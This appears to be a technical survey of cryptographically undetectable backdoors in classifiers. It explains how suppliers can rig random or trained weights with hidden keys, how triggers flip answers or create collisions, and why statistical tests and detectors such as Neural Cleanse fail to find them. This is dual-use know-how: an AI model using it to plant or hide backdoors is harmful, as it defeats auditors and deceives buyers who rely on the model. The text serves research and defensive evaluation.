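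How much this matters for random Fourier features is less clear, because clean networks of this type are already fragile at such distances. Adding a random vector of length 6.3 to an input typically moves each phase by several whole cycles, so its new fractional part is practically random and either answer is about equally likely. A certifier would be right to refuse even a clean network at that radius. Someone without the key could usually flip a given answer within a few random attempts. With the key, the first attempt always succeeds, and the same change works for every input.

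The theorem also covers networks whose final weights come from a training method with certified robustness. Such a method protects the linear classifier against small changes in its features, but the trigger flips the sign of every feature, which is the largest possible change for a feature vector of that length.

The obstacle would be more serious for a training method whose classifiers were robust at the trigger's distance. The signature backdoor can be added to the output of any training method, so the argument applies there too, but only to certifiers that query the model. Neither theorem settles the question for certifiers that read a deep network's weights. A certificate for a radius smaller than the trigger may also be true of a backdoored model, so a certificate for radius 1 gives no protection against a trigger of length 20.

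### Limits of the construction

Few commercial systems use random Fourier features. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights never change. Goldwasser and colleagues add a similar construction for random networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Alam and Saalmann still describe the class of models with known white-box backdoors as limited.

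Most neural networks also start from random weights, but gradient descent then adjusts all of them, and small changes can spoil the alignment. With a key of length 20, random changes of about 0.0125 to each weight, roughly 1% of a weight's typical size, would move the inner products by about a quarter of a cycle, and many features would no longer flip. This calculation is only a rough guide because gradient descent doesn't make random changes. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether someone could design a backdoor of this kind that survives training.

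The flip also depends on the final sum having no constant term. Suppose the features contribute 0.3 and the classifier adds a constant of 0.5. The total is 0.8 before the trigger and 0.2 after it, so the answer stays the same. A constant would protect every input whose features contribute less than the constant.

The trigger adds arbitrary decimal numbers, averaging about 2 in size, to some of the input's coordinates. Collins and colleagues point out that this also limits the backdoor, because the result must still make sense as an input. A loan application with a customer aged 41.7 might pass, but one with a fractional answer to a yes-or-no question would not.

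The most serious weakness for an attacker is that a bank with the same application from before and after "profile cleaning" can subtract one version from the other to obtain the key. The bank might well have such pairs, because a customer whose first application fails has a reason to clean the profile and apply again. Collins and colleagues make the related point that the same difference would keep appearing in logs between otherwise unrelated inputs.

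With the key, the bank can also prove that someone tampered with the model. It computes the inner product of the key with each weight vector and checks whether the results are close to half-integers. In a clean model, about 0.2% of the inner products would fall within 0.001 of a half-integer. The chance that all 1,200 would in a network of that size is about 10^(−3,239). A single pair therefore lets an investigator prove that the weights were rigged and, unlike a captured signature, also lets them activate the backdoor on new inputs.

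### A working version and its tests

Van Harskamp implemented this backdoor, along with the signature versions, in a 2025 thesis. Collins and colleagues, at Old Dominion University and a US National Security Agency laboratory, also implemented it in 2026 and tested it more extensively. They asked whether the attack required specialised cryptographic tools, and found that two general-purpose numerical libraries were enough.

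The main experiment used a network with 1,200 features, trained on 6,000 examples. Each input had 64 coordinates, 10 of which carried the secret. The backdoored model classified 68.8% of ordinary test inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. Adding the key changed the answer for 86.9% of inputs. A random fake key changed it for 48.9%, which matches the coin toss described above.

The success rate fell short of 100% because the sheets were too thick. The proof bounds the total error by roughly √m times the error in each feature. In the first version, inner products could miss a half-integer by 0.1, which gave a bound of about 3.5 for 1,200 features, large enough to change the sign of many totals. Reducing the permitted error to 0.001 lowered the bound to about 0.035 and raised the success rate to at least 99.8%, while the fake key still did no better than chance.

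Collins and colleagues then compared backdoored and clean models with six statistical tests. Three checked whether individual first-layer weights followed a bell curve and whether the weights had an unusual variance in any direction. The other three compared the models' outputs, including how often each model gave a particular answer and how confident it was. The tests found no significant difference at the usual 5% level, in either the first version or the one with thinner sheets.

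The researchers repeated two of the tests, one on the weights and one on the outputs, with 64 to 128 input coordinates, 5 to 40 of them secret. Again they found nothing significant. They had expected the backdoor to become easier to detect as the share of secret coordinates grew, so they found the absence of a trend reassuring. But the theory suggests that detection gets harder as the number of secret coordinates grows, so the backdoor should be hardest to hide when there are fewest.

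A test can also find nothing because it is too weak. To check for this, Collins and colleagues ran the same tests on two clean models and again found no difference. This shows that the tests seldom raise false alarms, but not that they would detect a real backdoor. Showing that would have required running them on a model with a flaw they should catch.

In a much cruder version, only 2 of the 64 coordinates would carry the secret. An auditor could examine each of the 2,016 pairs of coordinates from 36 angles, which makes about 73,000 plots, and a laptop would find the stripes in moments. Yet the model would very probably still pass the three weight tests, because the individual numbers would follow the bell curve almost exactly and no direction would have an unusual variance. The model could thus pass all six tests even though an auditor who knew the construction would easily find the backdoor.

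The theorem rules out detection by any efficient auditor, even one who knows exactly how the attack works and designs a test for it. But this holds only as the number of secret coordinates grows, and Collins and colleagues say they chose their sizes for convenience, without checking whether CLWE is hard at those sizes. They also didn't try an adaptive auditor, who would choose each query based on earlier answers, or test whether the backdoor survives further training. Their work shows that a competent programmer can build the mechanism, but it remains unknown how large a network must be for the backdoor to be safe from a determined auditor.

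Other researchers are examining the attack on standard datasets in *Rethinking the Stealthiness of Cryptographically Undetectable Backdoors in Practical RFF Learning*, a paper accepted by the data-mining conference KDD for 2026. The paper's code, CryptoAILab's *CryptoBackdoor*, uses the CIFAR-10 photographs and Covertype, a collection of forest records.

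## A backdoor that unlimited computing power cannot detect

An auditor with unlimited computing power could find the sheets in the Gaussian pancakes. In a paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Bogdanov and colleagues also rig the random first layer of a network, but they prove that clean and backdoored weights have almost the same distribution. Extra computing power therefore barely helps an auditor, and this part of the proof needs no hardness assumption. However, the attacker gets a more limited kind of control over the model.

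The proof measures the difference between two distributions by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each outcome. For a fair coin and a bent coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the probabilities differ by 0.1 for heads and 0.1 for tails, so the distance is 0.1.

The best strategy for someone who sees one toss and must name the coin is to answer "bent" on heads. This strategy gives that answer 60% of the time for the bent coin and 50% of the time for the fair coin, and the difference, 0.1, is its advantage. For any two distributions, the total variation distance is the largest advantage that any test can achieve, however long it runs.

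### Collisions instead of flipped answers

The backdoors in the previous two sections turn a small change in the input into a different answer. This one makes a large change in the input that leaves the output almost as it was. Two different inputs x and x′ form a δ-collision for a model M if

‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ.

Here the output M(x) is a list of numbers, such as an embedding. Search engines and face-recognition systems compare embeddings to find similar items. The backdoor key is a vector z with n entries, each +1 or −1. For every input x, M(x + z) is nearly equal to M(x). Adding a larger multiple of z changes the input more, but the output still stays close to M(x).

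Bogdanov and colleagues warn that collisions can cause false negatives and false positives in sensitive systems. Suppose a website compares the embeddings of uploaded pictures with those of banned ones. Someone with the key could distort a banned picture until no person would recognise it, and the website would still report a match.

But the holder can't choose the second input freely, because it is always the first input plus a multiple of the same noise-like pattern. Snoogle could change every figure in an approved loan application by adding a multiple of this pattern and keep the approval, but it couldn't turn a refusal into an approval. The researchers leave open whether a trainer could hide a stronger form of control in the same way.

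### Which networks the theorem covers

The theorem covers networks of any depth that meet three conditions. The first layer must multiply the input by an m × n matrix, with m much smaller than n, whose entries are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution and stay fixed during training. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances much. The inputs must be whole numbers within fixed bounds, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

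Many kinds of data meet the condition on inputs. Random matrices are also a standard tool for compressing data, because William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that they roughly preserve the distances between points in any fixed set that isn't too large. But developers of large image and language models normally train the first layer along with the rest.

The condition on later layers excludes even more networks. It rules out ordinary ReLU units, which turn every negative number into zero and so can merge points that were far apart. The theorem uses leaky ReLU units instead, which multiply negative numbers by a small constant. No later layer may have fewer outputs than inputs, which rules out an image classifier that ends with ten scores. Choudhary and colleagues criticise earlier provable backdoors for using architectures that bear little resemblance to deployed deep networks,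 and the same criticism applies here.

Concealment, however, depends only on the first layer, as it does with the pancakes, because the rest of the training is honest. The limit on shrinking distances is meant to stop outsiders from finding collisions in the later layers. A supplier could therefore hide the same vector in a network with ordinary ReLU units and still use it to produce collisions, but the proof would no longer rule out outsiders finding equally good ones.

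### Planting a vector that the matrix nearly cancels

Suppose one row of the matrix is (0.31, 1.24, −0.87, 0.05) and z is (1, −1, −1, 1). Their inner product is 0.31 − 1.24 + 0.87 + 0.05 = −0.01. Adding z to the input (120, 45, 200, 80) gives (121, 44, 199, 81), and the row's output changes only from −77.00 to −77.01. Adding 1 to every coordinate would change it by 0.73.

The key is a vector of signs that must make the entries in every row of the matrix nearly cancel. Only a tiny fraction of sign vectors do this, but there are so many sign vectors that nearly every wide random matrix has some that do. With 10,000 columns and 100 rows, a clean matrix has on average about 10^20 sign vectors for which every output is at most 2^(−99) times its typical size.

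The dishonest trainer chooses z at random first, then draws the matrix from the usual bell curve, restricted to matrices that nearly cancel z. This doesn't quite reproduce the clean distribution, because a matrix that nearly cancels many vectors can be reached from more choices of z and so comes up more often. Each matrix's probability is its clean probability times N, the number of vectors it nearly cancels, divided by the average of N.

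Suppose there were only three possible matrices, equally likely in honest training, and they had 99, 100 and 101 such vectors. The dishonest trainer would produce them with probabilities of 33.0%, 33.3% and 33.7%, a total variation distance of about 0.003 from honest training. If the counts were 0, 100 and 200, the distance would be 0.33. The backdoor is therefore well hidden only if the count varies little from one matrix to another.

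To prove this, Bogdanov and colleagues show that the average of N² exceeds the square of the average of N by at most order m/n, apart from a logarithmic factor and a term that vanishes quickly as m grows. Standard inequalities then give a total variation distance of order √(m/n), again up to a logarithmic factor. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the distance is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

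### What a distance of 0.1 leaves an auditor

At a distance of 0.1, the best possible auditor would guess correctly in the coin-flip game only 55% of the time. An auditor with unlimited time could list every sign vector that the matrix nearly cancels, but a clean matrix has about as many, and nothing distinguishes the one that the trainer chose.

A simple test nearly reaches the limit. The auditor squares all one million weights and adds them up. Each row of a backdoored matrix has almost no component in the direction of z, so its squared length averages 9,999 instead of 10,000. The total therefore averages 999,900 for a backdoored matrix and 1,000,000 for a clean one, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. Flagging every matrix with a total below 999,950 gives an advantage of about 0.03.

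Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this test has an advantage of order √(m/n). No other test, efficient or not, can improve on it by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor.

The small advantage grows with the number of models. Suppose a supplier has released 3,200 networks of this size, either all clean or all backdoored, each with a new key. An auditor who added up the totals for all of them would give the correct answer about 98% of the time.

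Cryptographers therefore call this advantage non-negligible, and the backdoor doesn't meet the 2022 definition of undetectability. A trainer could lower the advantage by compressing the input more, but it falls slowly. A distance of 0.001 would require about a million input coordinates per row.

### Why outsiders cannot find a collision

Anyone could find collisions if inputs could be any decimal numbers. A matrix with 100 rows and 10,000 columns gives 100 equations in 10,000 unknowns, and ordinary algebra finds a nonzero vector that the matrix maps to zero. The inputs must be whole numbers of limited size. If their size were unlimited, an outsider could multiply this vector by a huge factor and round it, and the rounding error would be tiny compared with the vector.

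For vectors of +1s and −1s, the best efficient methods reduce the outputs to about √(m/n) of their typical size. In the example, that is 0.1, while the best existing vectors reach about 10^(−30). *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) proves that no efficient method can do substantially better if lattice problems are hard in the worst case. The proof requires n to exceed a suitable power of m, so it doesn't cover matrices whose columns outnumber their rows only by a fixed factor.

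The proof turns a method for finding such vectors into a method for finding short lattice vectors. It starts with any lattice and draws many random points, spread so widely that their positions within the lattice's cells are practically uniform. These positions become the columns of a random matrix. If the method finds signs that make the columns nearly cancel, adding the original points with the same signs gives a point very close to a lattice point. That lattice point is a shorter vector than the ones used to describe the lattice.

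*Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) gives similar evidence for vectors of whole numbers between −B and B. With this wider range, an outsider can reduce the outputs relative to the vector's size by roughly another factor of B.

These results apply to clean random matrices, but an outsider attacking a backdoored model has a rigged one. A distance of 0.1 is too large to extend the results to rigged matrices, because an outsider who succeeded on 5% of backdoored models might succeed on no clean ones. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore also bound the Rényi divergence, a stricter measure of the difference between distributions. With this bound, a 5% success rate on backdoored models implies at least about 0.25% on clean ones, which the lattice assumption rules out.

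If someone found an efficient algorithm for lattice problems, auditors still couldn't tell whether a trainer had planted a vector, but outsiders might be able to find collisions as good as the trainer's. The same algorithm would let auditors detect the pancakes.

### Backdoor strength

Bogdanov and colleagues measure what the key adds by a ratio:

strength = (smallest output gap an efficient outsider can produce) / (largest output gap between x and x + z).

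If outsiders can get two outputs to within 0.1 of each other, and the key holder can always get them to within 0.001, the strength is 100. A backdoor with a strength below 1 gives the key holder no advantage over outsiders.

The theorem guarantees a strength of order 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β), up to logarithmic factors, where β is the ratio of the most to the least that the later layers can stretch a distance. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, 2^(n/m) is about 1.3 × 10^30 and √(nm) is 1,000, so the strength is about 10^27/β if we ignore constants.

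In a deep network, β can be very large. Leaky ReLU units usually multiply negative numbers by 0.01, so each layer can raise β by a factor of 100. Ten layers could reduce the guarantee to about 10^7, and fourteen could reduce it below 1, even if the weight matrices preserved distances perfectly.

Ordinary computer arithmetic also limits what the holder could gain in practice. The theorem allows weights with as many digits as the proof needs, but most networks compute with about seven significant digits or fewer. Rounding errors would be much larger than a gap as small as 10^(−30) of the usual size, so a user could observe an advantage of only perhaps a factor of a million.

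Bogdanov and colleagues report that the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 has a strength below 1 by this standard, meaning that people without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

Random changes to the input are one way to do this. By a rough calculation, adding a random vector of length 1 flips the answer about half the time. The key in the earlier example has length 20, so an outsider who can try a few times needs a change only a twentieth as long. A bank that worried only about the key would therefore miss a weakness that anyone could exploit.

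### Tests on clothing images and random matrices

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration with Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Each picture has 784 pixels, which a frozen first layer reduced to 256 numbers. Because the theorem does not cover ordinary classifiers, they trained the network to produce embeddings and then fitted a linear classifier to them.

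The classifier was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The researchers then made the pictures greyer, so that adding a multiple of z wouldn't push any pixel past pure black or white, and accuracy fell to about 86.5%. In their example, the embeddings of a picture of an ankle boot and its visibly altered version were much closer together than those of pictures of two different ankle boots.

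The demonstration shows that the mechanism works, but the theorem gives almost no guarantee for a network of this shape. With m = 256 and n = 784, the formulas give a distance of about 0.57 and a strength below 1. The researchers leave a precise estimate of the distance for future work.

They also tested how well outsiders could find collisions in a single random layer with 100 columns. They planted a vector and ran three search methods that didn't use the key. One picked the shortest column of the matrix, and the other two, both from the 2025 paper, had 100 attempts each. The table gives the output size for the planted vector and for the best vector the three methods found (smaller is better).

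| Rows | Planted vector | Best vector found without the key |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^(−10) | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10^(−10) | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10^(−10) | 0.13 |

The planted vector did better by a factor of 200 to 400 million. However, a backdoor this strong can't also be statistically undetectable at this size. A clean matrix with 10 rows and 100 columns has practically no chance of cancelling any sign vector to better than one part in a billion. An auditor with unlimited time could check all 2^100 sign vectors and conclude that someone had planted one. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this but think it's plausible that no efficient test would detect the backdoor. That would be a computational guarantee, like the one for the pancakes, and they haven't proved it.

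The evidence that efficient methods would fail is also limited. A fourth method, the classic LLL algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, finds the planted vector if the matrix cancels it too exactly. The researchers ran LLL only on matrices with up to 50 columns. With 15 rows and 50 columns, it failed when the cancellation was no more precise than one part in 100,000.

For larger matrices, they expect rounding errors to make LLL fail, however exact the cancellation is. But software can reduce these errors by carrying more digits, and they didn't try BKZ, a stronger method of the same kind. A standard test of whether each row follows a bell curve showed nothing unusual, but such a test is unlikely to detect a relationship among 100 entries.

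### Proving who trained a model

By the same theorem, an honest trainer can plant z and later reveal it to prove that a model is theirs. Anyone can check the claim by running the model on z and on an input of all zeros. The two outputs should be nearly equal. A model without a planted vector also has such collisions, but no efficient procedure finds one. Knowing z is therefore good evidence that the claimant, or someone who shared z with them, chose the first layer.

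This evidence can also count against a dishonest supplier, because an input captured before and after the trigger is applied reveals the key here too, or at least a multiple of it.

Revealing z gives everyone the key, so the simple version works only once. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof, which would show a judge that the trainer knows z without disclosing it. Such proofs are often slow, but they expect this one to be practical because the check runs the model only twice.

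The proof of ownership concerns only the first layer, so a company that supplied the random matrix and did none of the training could claim the whole model. A thief could erase the evidence by adding random noise to the first layer. With 10,000 columns, noise about a tenth the size of a typical weight would make z change each output by about a tenth of the usual amount. Outsiders can already find vectors that do the same. The thief would then have to check how much the noise had reduced the model's accuracy.

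## Backdoors hidden in the noise of pretrained image classifiers

The backdoors in the previous two sections need a first layer of random numbers that training never changes. Few image classifiers have one, and replacing a trained layer with random numbers would ruin the model. Choudhary and colleagues instead keep the trained weights, add a little random noise to some of them and hide a pattern in the noise. Their backdoor's security depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, a statistical problem that Goldwasser and colleagues had already used to plant a backdoor in a simpler network.

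### The sparse PCA problem

Principal component analysis, or PCA, looks for the directions in which data vary most. In the sparse version, the direction involves only a few of the coordinates. The solver receives t samples, each a list of d numbers, and has to say which of two distributions they came from:

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

In the first, all the numbers are independent and follow the standard bell curve. In the second, each sample also contains a random multiple of v, a secret vector of length 1 with only k nonzero entries. The variance along v is therefore 1 + θ instead of 1, and statisticians call this excess a spike.

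Suppose v has 22 equal nonzero entries among 512 coordinates, and θ = 1. Each secret coordinate then has a variance of 1.045, which is too close to 1 to distinguish with a handful of samples. The secret coordinates are also correlated, but an auditor searching for that correlation directly would have to check about 10^38 possible sets of 22 coordinates.

The problem gets easier as the spike or the number of samples grows. Choudhary and colleagues assume that no efficient test has more than an o(1) advantage if k is at most about √d and

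θ = o(k√(log d / t)).

One of the attacked networks has d = 512, k = 22 and t = 10, which makes the expression in brackets about 17. The o means that the ratio of θ to this expression must approach zero as d grows, so the formula doesn't establish that any particular θ is small enough at d = 512.

A simple test shows how rough a guide it is. The auditor squares all 5,120 numbers in the ten samples and adds them up. Without a spike, the total averages 5,120, with a standard deviation of about 100. With θ = 17, it averages about 5,290, which gives the auditor an advantage of a little over 0.5. When k is close to √d, this test starts to work once θ reaches a small multiple of √(d/t), where √(d/t) is about 7 here. That threshold grows more slowly than the stated boundary, so the assumption is slightly too strong for such k.

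The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from the planted clique problem, where the hidden set is a group of linked points instead of a group of coordinates that move together. In 2013, Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet showed how to turn the planted clique problem into sparse PCA, so an efficient test for sufficiently weak spikes would also find cliques that no known efficient method can find.

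### A network of random ReLU features

Goldwasser and colleagues apply sparse PCA to a network with one hidden layer. The honest trainer draws m weight vectors g₁, …, g_m from N(0, I). For an input x, the network computes the feature ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩) for each vector. It outputs +1 if the average of these features exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. Only the threshold depends on the training data.

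The dishonest trainer draws the vectors from N(0, I + θvvᵀ) and keeps v as the backdoor key. Whoever holds the key triggers the backdoor by adding a multiple λv to the input. The θvvᵀ term then makes the inner products vary more, and since ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, the average rises. The trigger can therefore turn a −1 into a +1, but not the reverse.

For a typical input of length 1, the inner products have variance 1 and the features average about 0.40. With θ = 1 and λ = 2, the trigger raises the variance to 1 + 2² × 2 = 9 and the feature average to 1.20.

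However, the key gives its holder very little advantage here, because the average in a clean network of this kind depends almost entirely on the input's length. Someone without the key can raise the average to 1.20 by tripling every number in the input, which is also a change of length 2, or by adding about 2.8 to a single coordinate.

The hidden spike also has to be weaker than the paper suggests. Goldwasser and colleagues let m grow in proportion to d and require only that θ stay below some constant. For d = m = 10,000 and k = 10, the boundary above is about 0.3. If θ = 1, the weights attached to each secret coordinate have a variance of about 1.1 rather than 1. Estimating this variance from 10,000 weight vectors gives a standard error of only 0.014, so an auditor can easily identify the ten secret coordinates. If k grows more slowly than √d, θ has to shrink as the network grows, which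 also shrinks the key's already small benefit. Goldwasser and colleagues say they didn't try to optimise the construction and meant it to show that their method isn't limited to one type of network.

### A spike beneath the noise

The classifiers that Choudhary and colleagues attack have two parts. An encoder turns an image into a list of features, which is 512 numbers long in ResNet-18. One or more fully connected layers then turn the features into a score for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. ResNet-18 has one such layer, with a column of 512 weights for each class. A class's score is the inner product of its column with the features.

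The attacker doesn't touch the encoder. Each attacked column w becomes

w + η + ξs.

The noise η changes every entry by a random amount with standard deviation τ. The vector s is the secret sparse direction, shared by every column in the layer, and ξ is a random coefficient with standard deviation σ. Dividing the added part by τ gives exactly a sample from the sparse PCA problem, with θ = σ²/τ². The clean reference model has the same noise but no spike, so its columns are w + η.

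The attacker also searches for a trigger, a faint pattern that moves the encoder's output along s when added to an image. The pattern changes no pixel by more than 24 of the 255 brightness levels. Suppose it moves the features by 5 units along s. If the target class has a coefficient of 2 and its closest rival has 1.2, the target's score rises by 10 and the rival's by 6. The target then wins if it was less than 4 points behind. The attacker gives the target class the largest coefficient to make this likely. The features of an ordinary image have only a small component along s, so the spike should barely affect the image's scores.

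In networks with several fully connected layers, the attacker relays the signal by adding spikes to the columns of a few dozen units in each earlier layer. The units with the largest positive coefficients respond most strongly to the trigger, and together they form the secret direction for the next layer.

### The reduction from sparse PCA

Suppose an auditor could tell the backdoored model from the noisy clean one. Then someone with ten samples of unknown origin could multiply them by τ, add them to the ten columns of the original classifier, and give the auditor the resulting model. That model is a clean reference model if the samples are pure noise and a backdoored one if they contain a spike, so the auditor's verdict would solve the sparse PCA problem with the same advantage.

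The argument holds even if the auditor knows the original weights. Subtracting them from the model's weights and dividing by τ recovers the ten samples, but the auditor still has to decide whether the samples contain a spike. Finding that the weights were changed doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because the clean reference model's weights were changed too.

For a network with several attacked layers, the proof replaces the noise with noise plus spike one layer at a time, so the total advantage is at most the number of attacked layers times the advantage for one layer. This step is less rigorous than the rest, because the secret direction in each layer depends on the coefficients in the layer before, and a solver who inserts samples of unknown origin can't make their hidden direction match the one those coefficients require. Choudhary and colleagues argue that no efficient auditor could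 exploit the mismatch, because recovering the earlier coefficients is itself a sparse PCA problem. The mismatch doesn't arise for ResNet-18 or for their vision transformer (ViT), which each have one attacked layer.

Choudhary and colleagues guarantee only that the advantage is o(1), because the planted clique conjecture gives no stronger bound. Known algorithms for sparse PCA also take less than exponential time, which rules out a negligible bound. For example, with θ = 1 and ten columns of 512 weights, the test that adds up squares has an advantage of about 0.04. A layer with 100 times as many features would reduce this only to about 0.004.

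All the experiments also use two refinements that fit the proof less well. In the proof, s is a random sparse direction, but in the experiments the attacker first finds a pattern that moves the features as far as possible and then derives s from that movement, so s is sparse only in a rotated set of coordinates. Since the encoder is unchanged, an auditor could run the same search. The researchers reply that searches from different random starting points lead to different directions, but they don't measure how different those directions are.

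The second refinement gives the most negative coefficients to the classes whose original weights point most strongly along s, which limits the scores of the classes competing with the target. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this changes only which coefficient goes with which class. But it also makes the coefficients depend on the original weights, a dependence that the samples in the reduction don't have. The proof would need an extra step to show that an efficient auditor can't exploit this dependence.

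### Results on nine networks

Choudhary and colleagues tested ResNet-18, ViT and ConvNet, a simple network with two convolutional layers. They used small images from CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and GTSRB (43 classes of German traffic signs). The table gives averages over ten runs. Attack success is the percentage of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. The last column shows attack success after 20 rounds of fine-tuning on a few hundred clean images.

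| Images | Network | Original accuracy (%) | Backdoored accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Success after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
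| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The attack is most reliable on CIFAR-10. On the traffic signs, its success rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of more than 20 percentage points for every network. The trigger also has some effect on networks without the backdoor. On SVHN, it caused the original ConvNet to classify 28.6% of images as the target class.

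Fine-tuning practically removed the backdoor from two networks but left it almost intact in two others. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which has happened. Accuracy doesn't help, because it recovers quickly in either case. One round of fine-tuning raised ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 79.1%, but the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time.

The researchers then ran three existing detectors on ten backdoored and ten noisy clean models for each of the nine combinations. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images to that class, and it flags the model if one class needs an unusually small pattern. FeatureRE does a similar search among the network's internal features, and UNICORN combines the two approaches. Their mean advantages were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21, for an overall mean of 0.12.

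An advantage of 0.12 is no better than chance in this experiment. The researchers take the absolute difference between the rates at which a detector flags backdoored and clean models, so luck can push a useless detector's score above zero but never below it. A detector that flagged every model at random with a probability of 30% would score about 0.16 on average with ten models of each kind. The small samples also limit what the result can prove. UNICORN flagged nine of ten backdoored ResNet-18 models on SVHN and four of ten clean ones, which may be luck or a real ability to detect the attack on that network.

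### What an accuracy test would find

An auditor who only measured accuracy would have done better than all three detectors. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor lowers ResNet-18's accuracy from 86.8% to 78.3%. That drop is about 20 times the standard error, which is about 0.4 percentage points for a test set of 10,000 images. Choudhary and colleagues don't count this as detection, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how well it would work. The noisy clean models also average 86.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs, compared with 4.3 points for the backdoored ones. If accuracy is normally distributed in both groups, an auditor who rejected every model below 85.5% would catch about 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly reject about 2% of the clean ones, an advantage of about 0.93.

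The auditor has to know what accuracy to expect. In the formal game it does, because it knows the clean reference distribution. A real buyer could compare the model with a published score for the same checkpoint, but would have no baseline if the supplier had trained a new model and advertised it as 78% accurate. For ViT, the accuracy drop on CIFAR-10 is only 0.2 points, about the same as the sampling error for a single model.

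Accuracy can be measured efficiently, so the theorem implies that this auditor's advantage must also shrink towards zero as the layers get wider. The result for ResNet-18 doesn't contradict that, because the theorem guarantees nothing at a width of 512, but it shows that this network isn't wide enough for the guarantee to apply. A buyer can't judge from the width alone when it will apply, because ViT's attacked layer has only 384 inputs, fewer than ResNet-18's, but ViT's accuracy hardly changes.

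An attacker could restore the accuracy by fine-tuning the model before releasing it. But the weights would then no longer be the original weights plus noise and a spike, so the proof wouldn't apply.

Choudhary and colleagues report the ratio θ/k for their attack, which ranges from 419 to 1,164 for ResNet-18. With k = 22, θ is between about 9,200 and 25,600, hundreds of times the boundary of 17. They argue that these settings are compatible with the theorem because the ratio does not systematically increase with width across their three networks. That is not enough, because the theorem requires θ to become vanishingly small compared with the boundary.

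At this strength, an auditor with the original weights would easily find the spike by subtracting them and measuring the angles between the ten columns of changes. If the changes were pure noise, the columns would be nearly at right angles, with cosines of around 0.04 in absolute value. With θ = 9,200, most pairs would point in almost the same or almost opposite directions, with cosines of around 0.9 in absolute value. The theorem is meant to cover exactly this auditor, so its guarantee doesn't apply to the models in the experiments.

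A buyer with an authentic copy of the original could use it instead, so this test matters more for judging the theorem than in practice. Without the originals, the auditor would have to look for a common direction in ten columns of trained weights, and honest training also produces common directions. None of the three detectors checks for a common direction, so their failure is weak evidence that an auditor who knows how the attack works would also fail.

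A weaker spike would bring the attack closer to the theorem's conditions, but the trigger would then have less effect on the scores. The attacker could compensate with more noise, but only until the noise began to change the model's answers. Choudhary and colleagues don't report how well the attack works with θ below the boundary.

### The dispute over the clean reference

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the theorem compares the backdoored model with the wrong baseline, a model with noise added to its weights, which ordinary training doesn't produce. Proving that the two noisy models look alike doesn't establish that either looks like a model an honest supplier would publish.

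Choudhary and colleagues anticipated the objection. They argue, as described earlier, that a sound detector must pass any noisy copy that gives the same answers as a clean original. The copies are counterexamples, so they needn't resemble naturally trained models.

In the experiments, the noisy copies gave the same answers as the originals on between 97.17% and 99.97% of the test images. The lowest figure was for ConvNet on CIFAR-10, where the noise changed the answer for nearly 300 of 10,000 images. Overall accuracy barely changed, though, and the trigger worked about as often on the noisy copies as on the originals. There is no sign that the noise itself creates a backdoor.

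If the theorem's conditions hold, no efficient detector can be right about every model that someone might construct. Eggen and colleagues ask instead whether a backdoored model would stand out among the models that people actually train, which the theorem doesn't cover. Their objection leaves the theorem true but makes it much less relevant to a buyer.

Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof relies on ReLU units, which many newer networks have replaced with smoother alternatives. This objection affects only the part of the proof about whether the signal gets through several layers. The argument for undetectability concerns the distribution of the weights, so it would be the same for any kind of unit.

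### Directions that a network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues propose a backdoor that needs no added noise. A network that distinguishes deer from horses must represent the two differently, so its internal features already contain a direction from one class to the other. An attacker can amplify that direction instead of introducing a random one.

The attacker adds an extra layer before the output and trains the whole network normally. They then collect the layer's outputs for images of a source class and a target class, and fit a linear boundary between the two groups. The key is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, with all but its largest entries set to zero. The attacker multiplies the layer's weights by a matrix that strengthens signals along the key, then merges the layer with the output layer so that the network has its usual architecture. The trigger is a blurred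 pattern that pushes images of the source class along the key.

If the layer's weights were independent bell-curve noise, this multiplication would produce exactly the spiked distribution of sparse PCA. Trained weights are not independent, and the key isn't random, so the earlier proofs don't apply. Eggen and colleagues state only as a conjecture that, for some settings, no practical test can determine whether a single set of weights came from ordinary training or from their attack, even if the auditor knows the key.

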